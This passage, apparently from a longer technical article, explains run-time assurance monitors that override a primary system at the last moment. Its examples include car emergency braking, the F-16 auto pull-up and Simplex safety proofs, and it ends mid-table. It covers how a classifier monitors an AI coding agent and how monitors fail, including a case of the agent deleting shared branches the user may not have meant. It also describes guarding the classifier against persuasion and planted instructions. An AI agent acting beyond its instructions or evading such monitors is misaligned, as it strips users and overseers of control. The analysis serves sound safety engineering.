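# Independent AI monitors that can override a primary system's action at the last moment

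## What a last-moment override is and how its errors are counted

Some automated systems check the action of a person or another system just before it takes effect, and can stop or replace it. Automatic emergency braking in cars is the most familiar example. Some fighter aircraft have a system that pulls them out of a dive, software companies screen the commands that AI agents issue, and a few writers have proposed something similar for missiles. Engineers call this run-time assurance, which means using a simpler, trusted mechanism to check and override a controller that nobody can fully verify.

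### An emergency stop, second by second

*Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), by the American motoring association AAA, reports timings from a closed course in California, where the association's drivers approached a stationary dummy car under instructions not to brake. In one run, a 2024 Subaru Outback approached the dummy from behind at just under 35 mph. At 160 feet, 3.1 seconds from impact at that speed, the dashboard showed a collision warning and the driver lifted off the accelerator. About 1.2 seconds later, at 97 feet, the car began braking automatically, and it stopped 8 feet short of the dummy.

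The driver is the primary system, which chooses and starts the action (driving on at 35 mph). The monitor is the pair of forward cameras plus the software that predicts a collision from their images. Braking is the fallback, which is what happens instead when the monitor overrides. The commit point is the moment after which nothing can prevent or undo the effects. We can estimate it for this run from the peak braking of 0.96 g that AAA recorded for the Outback at this speed. Braking that hard throughout would stop the car in a little over 40 feet, so the commit point came about 0.8 seconds before impact. The monitor acted roughly a second before the commit point, which left room to brake gently.

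A 2018 Nissan Rogue did worse in the same test. It began braking late, at 57 feet, but probably still in time to stop. A steady 0.7 g would have been enough, and the same car had reached 0.84 g in the 12 mph runs. Instead, it averaged about a third of a g and hit the dummy at 25.5 mph. So the monitor detected the danger before the commit point, but the fallback was too weak or built up too slowly.

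*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car approaching a wall to make the idea of a commit point precise. At 100 mph and two feet from the wall, the car has not yet hit anything, but no use of the controls can prevent a crash. The paper separates the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set of states in which the machine can still avoid ever breaking one. A monitor has to act at the edge of the smaller set.

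### An aircraft, a coding agent and a weapon

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then "pull up", while the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

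The coding example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model checks commands like this one, known as tool calls, before they run, and Anthropic designed it to block this deletion. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

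Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, suggest that a missile's seeker could recognise a Red Cross symbol in the target area and abandon an ordered strike in favour of a failsafe. This weapon exists only as a proposal. It would react only to protected objects that the people who chose the target had not expected there.

### Warnings, approvals and reviews

A warning leaves the primary system in control of the action. It works only if someone is able to respond and has enough time. No one in the F-16 was able to respond. In cars, the driver often has too little time. In the AAA tests at 25 and 35 mph, the 2024 Nissan Rogue warned the driver and started braking almost simultaneously.

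Human approval resembles an override in that it can stop an action before the commit point. But it holds up every action until a person answers, which is no use to a car two seconds from a collision, and the person tires of answering. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, Anthropic reports, and the company describes a fatigue in which people stop reading what they approve. (The 93% does not establish this by itself. Most of those commands may have been fine.)

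Review after the fact can help only where someone can reverse the damage or learn from it. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, because version control records the changes for the user to inspect. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. These actions reach their commit point as soon as they run. Galliott and Scholz's weapon would also keep a log for later review, which might improve later strikes but could not reverse a strike already made.

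### Block, replace, redirect

An override can block the action, replace it with another, or redirect the primary system so that it chooses again. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives a theory of blocking and replacing for computer programs. Its monitor takes in the sequence of actions that a program attempts and outputs the sequence that actually takes place. The simplest version can only halt the program. Others can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions. An "edit automaton" can do all three, so it can replace one action with another. Some of these monitors can enforce security policies that others cannot.

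Hobbs and colleagues describe the monitor for a moving machine as a function that takes the machine's state $x$ and the primary system's desired input $u_{des}$, and returns the input $u_{act}$ that the machine actually receives. This input must keep the machine safe and should otherwise stay as close to $u_{des}$ as possible. Some monitors switch entirely to a backup controller, as in the Simplex design, while others adjust the input only as far as safety requires.

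Redirection works only if the primary system can use the reason it is given for a refusal. When the classifier in auto mode blocks a tool call, the agent receives the refusal with an explanation and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to the user. A mistaken refusal therefore usually means that the agent has to retry once.

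A monitor that can only block actions falls back on doing nothing, which is safe only if delay does no harm. If it blocks the deletion of the branches, they are still there tomorrow, but if it cancels an unconscious pilot's inputs, the aircraft is still diving. Koopman and Wagner's *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges* describes how this differs between vehicles. Lifts and trains can stop. A car usually can too, though not while accelerating onto a motorway that has no hard shoulder. An aircraft has to keep working until it lands. A missile in flight seems closer to the aircraft, since its warhead must still come down somewhere if the strike is aborted.

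In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) reached a related conclusion that small, trusted pieces of software that control everything a larger system does can guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur. Deleting the wrong branch is a fault of commission. A gate that can only refuse actions cannot correct a fault of omission, such as failing to pull up an aircraft, because it cannot start the manoeuvre itself.

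A more active fallback requires a more capable monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for everything would be almost unusable. Distinguishing them requires a learned model, which makes mistakes of its own.

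### Four outcomes

Every checked action ends in one of four ways.

| Outcome | The action was | The monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pass | safe | let it through | A car on a clear road carries on without braking |
| Correct intervention | dangerous | overrode it | The 2024 Outback brakes for the dummy car |
| False intervention | safe | overrode it | A car stops at an empty crossing |
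| Miss | dangerous | let it through | The 2024 Rogue, at 55 mph, neither warns nor brakes |

The miss in the last row happened twice in the AAA tests, and both times the driver had to swerve. The same car had stopped in all five of its runs at 45 mph.

Testers usually report two rates. The false-positive rate, as Anthropic defines it, is the share of safe actions that the monitor blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor that outputs nothing can enforce any policy, though seldom usefully. They therefore require a monitor to be both sound (everything it lets through obeys the policy) and transparent (it leaves the meaning of acceptable behaviour unchanged). Real monitors lower one error rate by raising the other. Koopman and Wagner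 doubt that a pedestrian detector could miss a child in a crossing only once in ten million hours without causing an unacceptable number of stops at empty crossings.

Real events are hard to place in the table. The table classifies the monitor's judgement, not the result, so the 2018 Rogue's intervention counts as correct even though the car crashed. An override also removes the evidence of whether it was needed. The test-track driver had been told not to brake, but on a road nobody can observe what the driver would have done half a second later. In the branch-deletion case, whether the deletion was dangerous depends on what the user intended.

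The two rates are also a poor guide to daily use without the base rate, the share of checked actions that are dangerous. If very few actions are dangerous, most of a monitor's interventions may be false even if it seldom blocks a safe action, because it checks so many safe ones.

### Failing together, and four kinds of independence

A monitor adds nothing when it fails along with the primary system. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause or one kind of difficulty defeats both. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, written for the US nuclear regulator in 1994, explains why software had made the problem worse. Shared failures in the older analogue equipment came mostly from slow processes such as corrosion and wear, but copies of a program do not wear out at different times. Wyman and Johnson's *Defense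 Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* warns that identical software in identical backup systems can fail in all of them at once. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's most recent guidance on the problem is *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). Systems with no components in common can also fail together, as when fog hides a pedestrian from both a driver and a camera.

The usual remedy is to make the monitor independent, which can mean at least four things. The monitor may run on different code or a different model, so that it does not automatically share the primary system's defects. It may use different information. The 2024 Outback's monitor uses only cameras, so glare that blinds the driver might blind it too, whereas the Rogue's also uses radar. Where several components use software for similar functions, a Canadian regulatory guide discussed by the US National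 Academies treats different code as insufficient and calls for other differences too, including independent and diverse sensors. Different people may have developed the monitor, in the hope that they will not misread the requirements in the same way as the primary system's developers. Finally, the monitor may be isolated so that the primary system cannot disable it, corrupt it or influence it with arguments. Ligatti and colleagues note that their results no longer apply when a program tampers with its monitor's code or data.

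A monitor can be independent in one of these senses and not in another, and strengthening one kind of independence can weaken another. In auto mode, one Claude model checks another, and Anthropic built both. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. This makes the classifier harder to influence but leaves it with less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up. Emergency braking is deliberately left open to the driver's influence. Transport Canada notes that a driver can cancel the braking, for example by turning the steering wheel.

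### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can cover every action the primary system might choose, including those nobody thought to test. The proof applies to equations that model the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee becomes invalid when the real machine departs from them significantly. Probability models calculate the consequences of given error rates, a base rate and some degree of shared failure. They are good at exposing bad arithmetic, such as multiplying two failure rates as if the failures were unrelated, but somebody still has to measure the rates.

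Experiments can measure these errors, but only in the cases the experimenters picked. In the AAA tests, the three 2024 cars avoided the dummy in all 45 runs at up to 35 mph. Two of them were also tested at 55 mph, and neither stopped successfully in any run. Experiments also can't measure very rare failures. A typical target for passenger transport is one catastrophe per billion hours, which Koopman and Wagner calculate is one in about 114,000 years of continuous running.

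Records from systems in use cover more real roads and real users than any test track can. However, a prevented crash leaves little trace, and people who have the monitor may differ from people who do not. Accident investigators can often establish whether the monitor was switched on, what it detected, and why the override came late or not at all. Because they start from failures, their reports do not show how often the same monitor worked, but a single report is enough to refute a claim that some failure could never happen.

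## When a monitor with a safe fallback can guarantee safety

Under certain conditions, engineers can prove that a monitor will keep a machine safe whatever the primary system does. The best-known design that allows such a proof is the Simplex architecture from the 1990s.

### How Simplex works

Simplex came out of a problem with software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a better production process because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production. The standard protection against computer faults was to run copies of a program on several machines and use the majority's output, but this makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the system keeps using the old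 version's output, and if they upgrade the majority, it uses the new version's output even when a bug has made it wrong.

Sha and colleagues proposed running the new software alongside a trusted safety controller and judging the new software by its effect on the machine, so the two controllers need not produce the same output. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin work differently, but both give passengers the oxygen they need. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members put bugs into the control software. According to Sha and colleagues, such changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

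Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe its three parts. The advanced controller is the primary system, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe. The baseline controller is the fallback, which engineers have certified to keep the machine within a safe region. The decision module is the monitor, and engineers certify that too. The parts interact in a repeating cycle:

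1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the machine would reach by the next check.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

The fallback can be much less capable than the primary system. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only has to maintain or recover safety, so a controller that can only stop the car may be enough.

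Run-time assurance generalised this design. Its primary system can be a human pilot or a neural network, according to Hobbs and colleagues. *GURU* (2026) traces the design's use in flight control and spacecraft autonomy.

### Recoverable states and the proof

A state is recoverable if the fallback, taking over from there, would keep the machine safe from then on. In symbols, let $C$ be the set of states that break no safety rule, and let $\phi_b(t;x)$ be the state that the machine reaches after the fallback has run for time $t$ from state $x$. The recoverable set is

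$$R = \{x : \phi_b(t;x) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

The set depends on the fallback. A car with weak brakes has fewer recoverable states than the same car with good ones.

Under the switching rule, the monitor allows an action only if it leads to a state in $R$. Suppose the machine starts in $R$. If the monitor allows the primary system's action, the next state is in $R$, because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor refuses, the fallback acts, and the next state is again in $R$, because the fallback can still keep the machine safe from there. By induction, the machine is in $R$ after every step. Every state in $R$ is safe, so the machine never breaks a safety rule.

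The argument applies however the primary system chooses its actions, even if they come from a random number generator. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved a version of it at NASA with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. They treat the primary system as a black box, although their drone examples assume limits on its speed.

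The monitor still needs a way to tell whether a state is in $R$. For simple machines, engineers can calculate the whole set in advance. For complex ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state at each check. Because the simulation can't run forever, it must end in a state that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely, such as a parked car. Hobbs and colleagues caution that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

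### The latest moment to brake

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set has a simple formula. Suppose that the car travels at speed $v$, that $t$ seconds pass between the trigger and the braking, and that the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate $a$. The car covers $vt$ during the delay and $v^2/2a$ while braking, so the latest safe trigger distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

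Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It travels 6 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking, so it needs 31 metres to stop.

A designer has a good reason to wait until 31 metres, because at 40 metres an attentive driver may be about to brake or change lanes, and an automatic stop would then be a false intervention. The longer the monitor waits, the fewer of these cases remain. Hobbs and colleagues report that designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up system similarly regarded a pull-up as free of nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. That figure was based on when test pilots felt a recovery should start.

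But waiting leaves no margin for error. If a wet road allows braking at only 6 m/s², the car needs 39.3 metres. A monitor that still triggers at 31 metres leaves 25 metres after the delay, and the car hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 25} = 10$ m/s. The override still helps, because an impact at half the speed has a quarter of the energy. The designer could always assume a wet road, but the monitor would trigger about 0.4 seconds earlier than necessary on dry roads. A monitor that could measure the road's grip would avoid this choice.

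### Filters that change the action as little as possible

When a Simplex monitor hands over to the fallback, a car may go straight to full braking. A filter that only adjusts the primary system's input intervenes more gradually. At each instant, it picks the input closest to the desired one that still meets a safety condition:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

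Here $h(x)$ is the safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe set, and $\dot h$ is its rate of change under the input $u$. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but cannot shrink at all once it reaches zero.

In the braking example, ignoring the delay, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance $v^2/2a$. Suppose the filter lets the margin shrink each second by no more than its current size. At 20 m/s with 20 metres of margin, the driver can hold a steady speed but not accelerate. With 10 metres of margin, the filter brakes at 4 m/s², and with no margin, it brakes at the full 8 m/s². The filter changes nothing if the driver is already braking hard enough.

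The filter intervenes as little as possible at each instant, but not necessarily over the whole approach. It begins to act earlier than Simplex would, so a driver who habitually brakes late but safely will notice more interventions, though milder ones. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a problem of this kind, the filters were slightly more conservative. They give the example of the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a group of small robots. Checking every program in advance would be too much work for the staff, so a filter prevents collisions. Such a filter works only if some permitted input meets the condition, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds none.

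### Black-Box Simplex

Proving in advance that a fallback is safe can be as hard as proving it for the primary system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need for this proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking each of the fallback's plans while the machine runs.

The monitor always keeps a plan that it has already checked. At each step, the primary system proposes a command, and the fallback builds a plan that begins with it. The monitor checks whether this new plan is "permanently safe", meaning that the machine stays safe throughout the plan and would remain safe if it then repeated the last command forever. If the new plan passes, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If not, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command of the old plan.

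The safety proof also uses induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. Either controller can therefore be wrong at any step without causing an accident.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about when the primary system keeps control. The primary system's commands always go through if each one leads to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists, the fallback finds such a plan whenever there is one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

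A test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s that flew towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system for drones. Earlier work had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft, and it was unreliable with more. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, never let them get closer than 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and so changed their paths much less.

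In the hardest case, with 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the minimum. As in the braking example, the monitor gave the primary system more freedom by using nearly all of the margin. Half a foot was enough because the monitor predicted the aircraft's motion with the same model that the simulation used to move them. The test therefore shows that the method can handle bad controllers, but not how well it would work if the monitor's model of the aircraft were wrong.

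### Testing the assumptions

The proofs assume that the monitor receives true sensor readings, that its model of the world is correct, that a working fallback exists, and that the switch to the fallback happens in time. In the braking example, breaking any one of these assumptions leads to a crash.

| Change to the example | Distance the car needs | Result if the monitor triggers at a reading of 31 m |
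|---|---|---|
| None | 31 m | The car stops at the obstacle |
| The sensor reads 5 m too far | 31 m | The car hits at 8.9 m/s |
| The road is wet (6 m/s²) | 39.3 m | The car hits at 10 m/s |
| The brakes fail | No distance is enough | The car hits at 20 m/s |
| The delay is 0.6 s | 37 m | The car hits at 9.8 m/s |

**Sensor readings.** A designer who knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than 5 metres can set the trigger at 36 metres. This restores the guarantee but causes more false interventions. The proof then depends on the 5-metre limit, which is hard to establish for a camera and a neural network. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how the guarantees of such filters combine with uncertain perception as an open challenge. Larger errors can make the monitor itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a navigation failure might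 lead an automatic pull-up system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. False sensor data has contributed to real crashes.

An AI agent learns about the world largely from its tools' replies, which can also be false. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with replies that do not match what the tool did. For example, a payment might go through but the agent might receive an error message and pay again. The paper proposes checking the actual state before retrying.

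**The model of the world.** Damage to the machine can make the model wrong, as a wet road can. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so a fallback that worked for the intact machine may no longer work. Engineers can replace a single prediction with a range of possible outcomes and require all of them to be safe. But the range widens as the monitor looks further ahead, and a wider range makes the monitor refuse more actions.

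A model can also leave out interactions between monitors. Phan and colleagues describe a battery-powered rover with one monitor for mission planning and another for navigation. When the battery runs low, the first monitor sends the rover back to a charging station. The calculation of reserve power assumes that the rover returns under the navigation system's fallback controller. If navigation stays with its advanced controller, the rover may run out of power on the way, so the two monitors have to switch together.

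Since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, the initial safe plan in the F-16 simulations was for every aircraft to fly in circles forever. The proof allows this, but a real aircraft would run out of fuel, so the plan only gives someone time to intervene.

For an agent that edits files, the fallback might be to restore the original. Before allowing a change, the system in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) checks that an independent, byte-for-byte copy of the file exists, instead of relying on the agent to have called a backup tool. With that copy, the change can be undone. The agent has no equivalent fallback for an email it has already sent.

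The fallback may also depend on the same sensors as the monitor. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the fallback and the decision to allow an action.

A real monitor checks the machine at intervals, so it must switch to the fallback early enough to allow for the machine's movement between checks. Slagel and colleagues include this interval in their proof for a drone that follows another and must not get too close, but the trigger formula printed in their paper appears to contain a mistake. For a closing speed of 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² and checks every 0.3 seconds, the formula gives 24.6 metres plus the required spacing. The correct figure is 31 metres plus the spacing, as in the braking example. The computer-checked proof may well use the right formula, but an engineer who copied the printed one would lose the safety guarantee.

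The monitor also needs time to compute. If a check in Black-Box Simplex takes too long, the monitor abandons it and follows the stored plan. Slow computation therefore does not make the machine unsafe, but it reduces the primary system's control, possibly by a lot. Mehmood and colleagues' simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second step. A real system would probably need faster or parallel computation.

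### When the monitor is a learned classifier

Simplex's safety guarantee holds even if the primary system is unproven, and Black-Box Simplex's holds even if the fallback is unproven too, but both require a proven monitor. The induction in the safety proof works because the monitor never accepts an action that leads to an unrecoverable state. A learned classifier accepts some dangerous actions by mistake, and after one such mistake the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback can keep the system safe.

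Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" If a second monitor checked the first, a third would have to check the second, and so on. Simplex avoids this by keeping the monitor simple enough to verify. Nobody can yet verify a large language model that judges whether a command is harmful.

In some cases engineers can verify a learned component. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a method for checking neural networks that certify a controller as safe. The method checks the certificate over a short period ahead while the machine runs, which is possible because the certificate has to meet an exact mathematical condition. Verification is harder for a robot that works from camera images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) presents a learned filter for such robots, tested on the block-stacking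 game Jenga, and acknowledges that "safety cannot be guaranteed in all cases". The filter halts the robot when the filter's predictions become too uncertain. This helps only if the filter detects that uncertainty and stopping is safe.

Safety is also harder to guarantee for AI agents, because nobody has an equation that predicts the effects of an arbitrary tool call, or an exact definition of the states a user would consider safe. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting ideas such as Simplex to these agents as an open question. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that testing alone cannot provide a guarantee, because designers cannot list all the ways an agent might fail. That is a good argument against treating test results as a guarantee, but the results can still show which of two classifiers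 makes fewer mistakes on the cases tested.

Engineers could still prove things about the software around the classifier, for example that no tool call runs without the classifier's approval and that a refused call has no effect. They can also prove that a system follows rules they can state exactly. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and overspend because each acts without seeing the other's purchase. The paper argues for a design that mathematically guarantees the limit, instead of asking a language model whether each change is acceptable, as some systems do. Tether, a verified policy monitor for agents, also relies on rules that someone has written down. But Claude Code's classifier has to handle requests such as "clean up old branches", where the user has not said which branches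 must survive.

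## What probability says about false interventions, rare dangers and shared failures

A monitor that makes mistakes can still be worth having if its correct interventions prevent more harm than its false ones cause. Whether they do depends on how often the primary system's actions are dangerous and how accurate the monitor is.

### The condition for a net gain

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Let $H$ be the average harm that a correct intervention prevents and $K$ the average harm that a false one causes, both in the same unit, such as injuries, money or hours of work. The monitor produces a net gain if

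$$\pi(1-m)H > (1-\pi)fK.$$

The left side is the harm prevented per checked action, and the right side is the harm caused. $H$ can be smaller than the accident's full harm, because the fallback may only make the accident less severe, as in the wet-road example. $K$ also depends on the fallback. A needless stop wastes a few seconds on an empty street but may cause a rear-end collision on a motorway.

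Dividing both sides by $\pi(1-m)K$ gives

$$\frac{H}{K} > \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi(1-m)}.$$

The right side is now the number of false interventions for each correct one. If a monitor makes 50 false interventions for every correct one, a correct intervention has to prevent more than 50 times the harm that a false one causes.

### Choosing the threshold

A learned monitor typically computes a score for each action and intervenes if the score is above a threshold. Suppose that the score is an accurate probability $p$ that the action is dangerous. Intervening then prevents an average harm of $pH$ and causes an average harm of $(1-p)K$. The two are equal at

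$$p^* = \frac{K}{H+K},$$

so the monitor should intervene whenever $p$ is above $p^*$. If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability of a crash passes 1%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait for 50%.

The base rate does not appear in this formula because $p$ already takes it into account, but it is easy to calibrate $p$ to the wrong base rate. Suppose designers calibrate a monitor on test cases, half of which are dangerous, and it gives an action a score of 50%. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous in real use, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.01%, so a monitor that keeps its old scores will intervene far too often.

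The best threshold also varies with the action, since deleting a scratch file does much less harm than deleting a customer database. In a moving car, it varies with time as well. The estimate of $p$ usually improves as the car gets closer to the obstacle, but $H$ starts to fall after the last safe moment to brake.

### Measuring the gain

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for monitors that check a learned vision system. Each is an average over the situations that the system may meet:

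- **Safety gain** is the system's safety score with the monitor minus its score without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the score that the system would get with perfect vision minus its score with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is how much of its task the system completes without the monitor minus how much it completes with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest scoring, each uncaught error counts as a loss of one unit of safety, and each false alarm as a loss of one unit of the task. Safety gain is then $\pi(1-m)$, residual hazard is $\pi m$ and availability cost is $(1-\pi)f$, so the monitor produces a net gain when $H$ times the safety gain exceeds $K$ times the availability cost.

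Scoring a monitor frame by frame can be badly misleading, as Guerin and colleagues found with a simulated car. In 53 runs, the car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, while smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults spoiled the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if objects appeared more suddenly than was plausible. It did well on individual frames, catching about three quarters of the vision system's errors and raising false alarms in 6.5% of frames. But without the monitor, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of these accidents while cutting the car's driving time by 80%.

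The availability figures differ so much because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after a needless stop, so the 80% figure is probably too pessimistic. The frame-by-frame figure is too optimistic because it counts only one lost frame per false alarm.

False interventions can also make a system less safe. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to land in an emergency. The monitor re-examines the proposed landing sites at full resolution and rejects any that contain part of a road or building. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by the sites it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone came down. It sometimes made the outcome less safe because it had rejected a good site.

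### When danger is rare

Anthropic reports that the classifier in auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of safe ones. Its quick filter flags suspicious tool calls, and a slower check then clears most of the false alarms. The quick filter alone would miss only 6.6% of dangerous actions but would block 8.5% of safe ones.

Suppose that an agent makes 1 million tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous. The 100 is an assumption.

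| | Full classifier | Quick filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls that it blocks | 83 | 93 |
| Safe calls that it blocks | 4,000 | 85,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 2% | 0.1% |
| False blocks per correct block | 48 | 910 |

About 98% of the calls the full classifier blocks are safe, even though it blocks only one safe call in 250. It is still worth having if a dangerous call does more than 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

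The 910 in the last row comes from comparing the quick filter with no monitor. Compared with the full classifier, the quick filter catches about 10 more dangerous calls and blocks about 81,000 more safe ones, or about 7,800 for each extra catch. For someone who already has the full classifier, the quick filter is therefore better only if a dangerous call is more than 7,800 times as harmful as a false block.

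If the agent's retry after a false block wastes 30 seconds, the full classifier saves more time than it wastes when each catch saves more than 24 minutes of work on average. Each extra catch by the quick filter has to save about 65 hours to break even. That may be reasonable for an agent with access to a company's main database, but hardly for one tidying up a test project.

Even this understates the harm done by the quick filter, because false blocks accumulate. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach auto mode's limit of 20 refusals in a session after about 235 checked calls on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. False blocks then interrupt the user as well as causing retries.

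All these ratios depend heavily on the base rate. The full classifier would need a harm ratio of about 5 if 1,000 calls in a million were dangerous, but about 480 if 10 were. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the same asymmetry in systems that shut down nuclear reactors. If emergencies are rare, failures to shut down in an emergency are rare too, but needless shutdowns do not become rarer.

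### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

If a driver makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of dangers, the two rates can be multiplied to estimate that one situation in 100,000 ends badly only if the monitor is no worse in the situations where the driver makes mistakes.

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the primary system chooses a dangerous action in situation $x$, and $b(x)$ the probability that the monitor would miss it. Suppose that in any one situation the two fail independently. Averaged over all situations, the probability that both fail is

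$$E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a(x)]\,E[b(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(a(x),b(x)).$$

The first term is the product of the two average rates. The covariance is positive if the monitor tends to be worse where the primary system is worse.

This result comes from research on running several versions of a program side by side. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered programs that separate teams write to the same specification, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programs picked at random both fail with probability $E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard. So teams that never communicate will still tend to write programs that fail together, because they find the same inputs hard.

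Assuming that two programs fail independently can greatly understate how often they fail together. The review *Modelling software design diversity* gives an invented example with five possible inputs, in which a program fails 0.58% of the time on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but the correct figure is 370 in 100,000. The review adds that the same question of independence arises for code that keeps a controller's commands within safe limits.

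*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard. The covariance can then be negative, which means the pair fails together less often than independence would predict. A radar monitor that works best in fog, where the driver is worst, might come close to this. But *Modelling software design diversity* finds no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, so engineers have to measure it.

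#### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, perhaps because of fog, and the rest are ordinary.

| Situation | Share of situations | Primary system errs | Monitor misses | Both fail, per million situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 50% | 250 |
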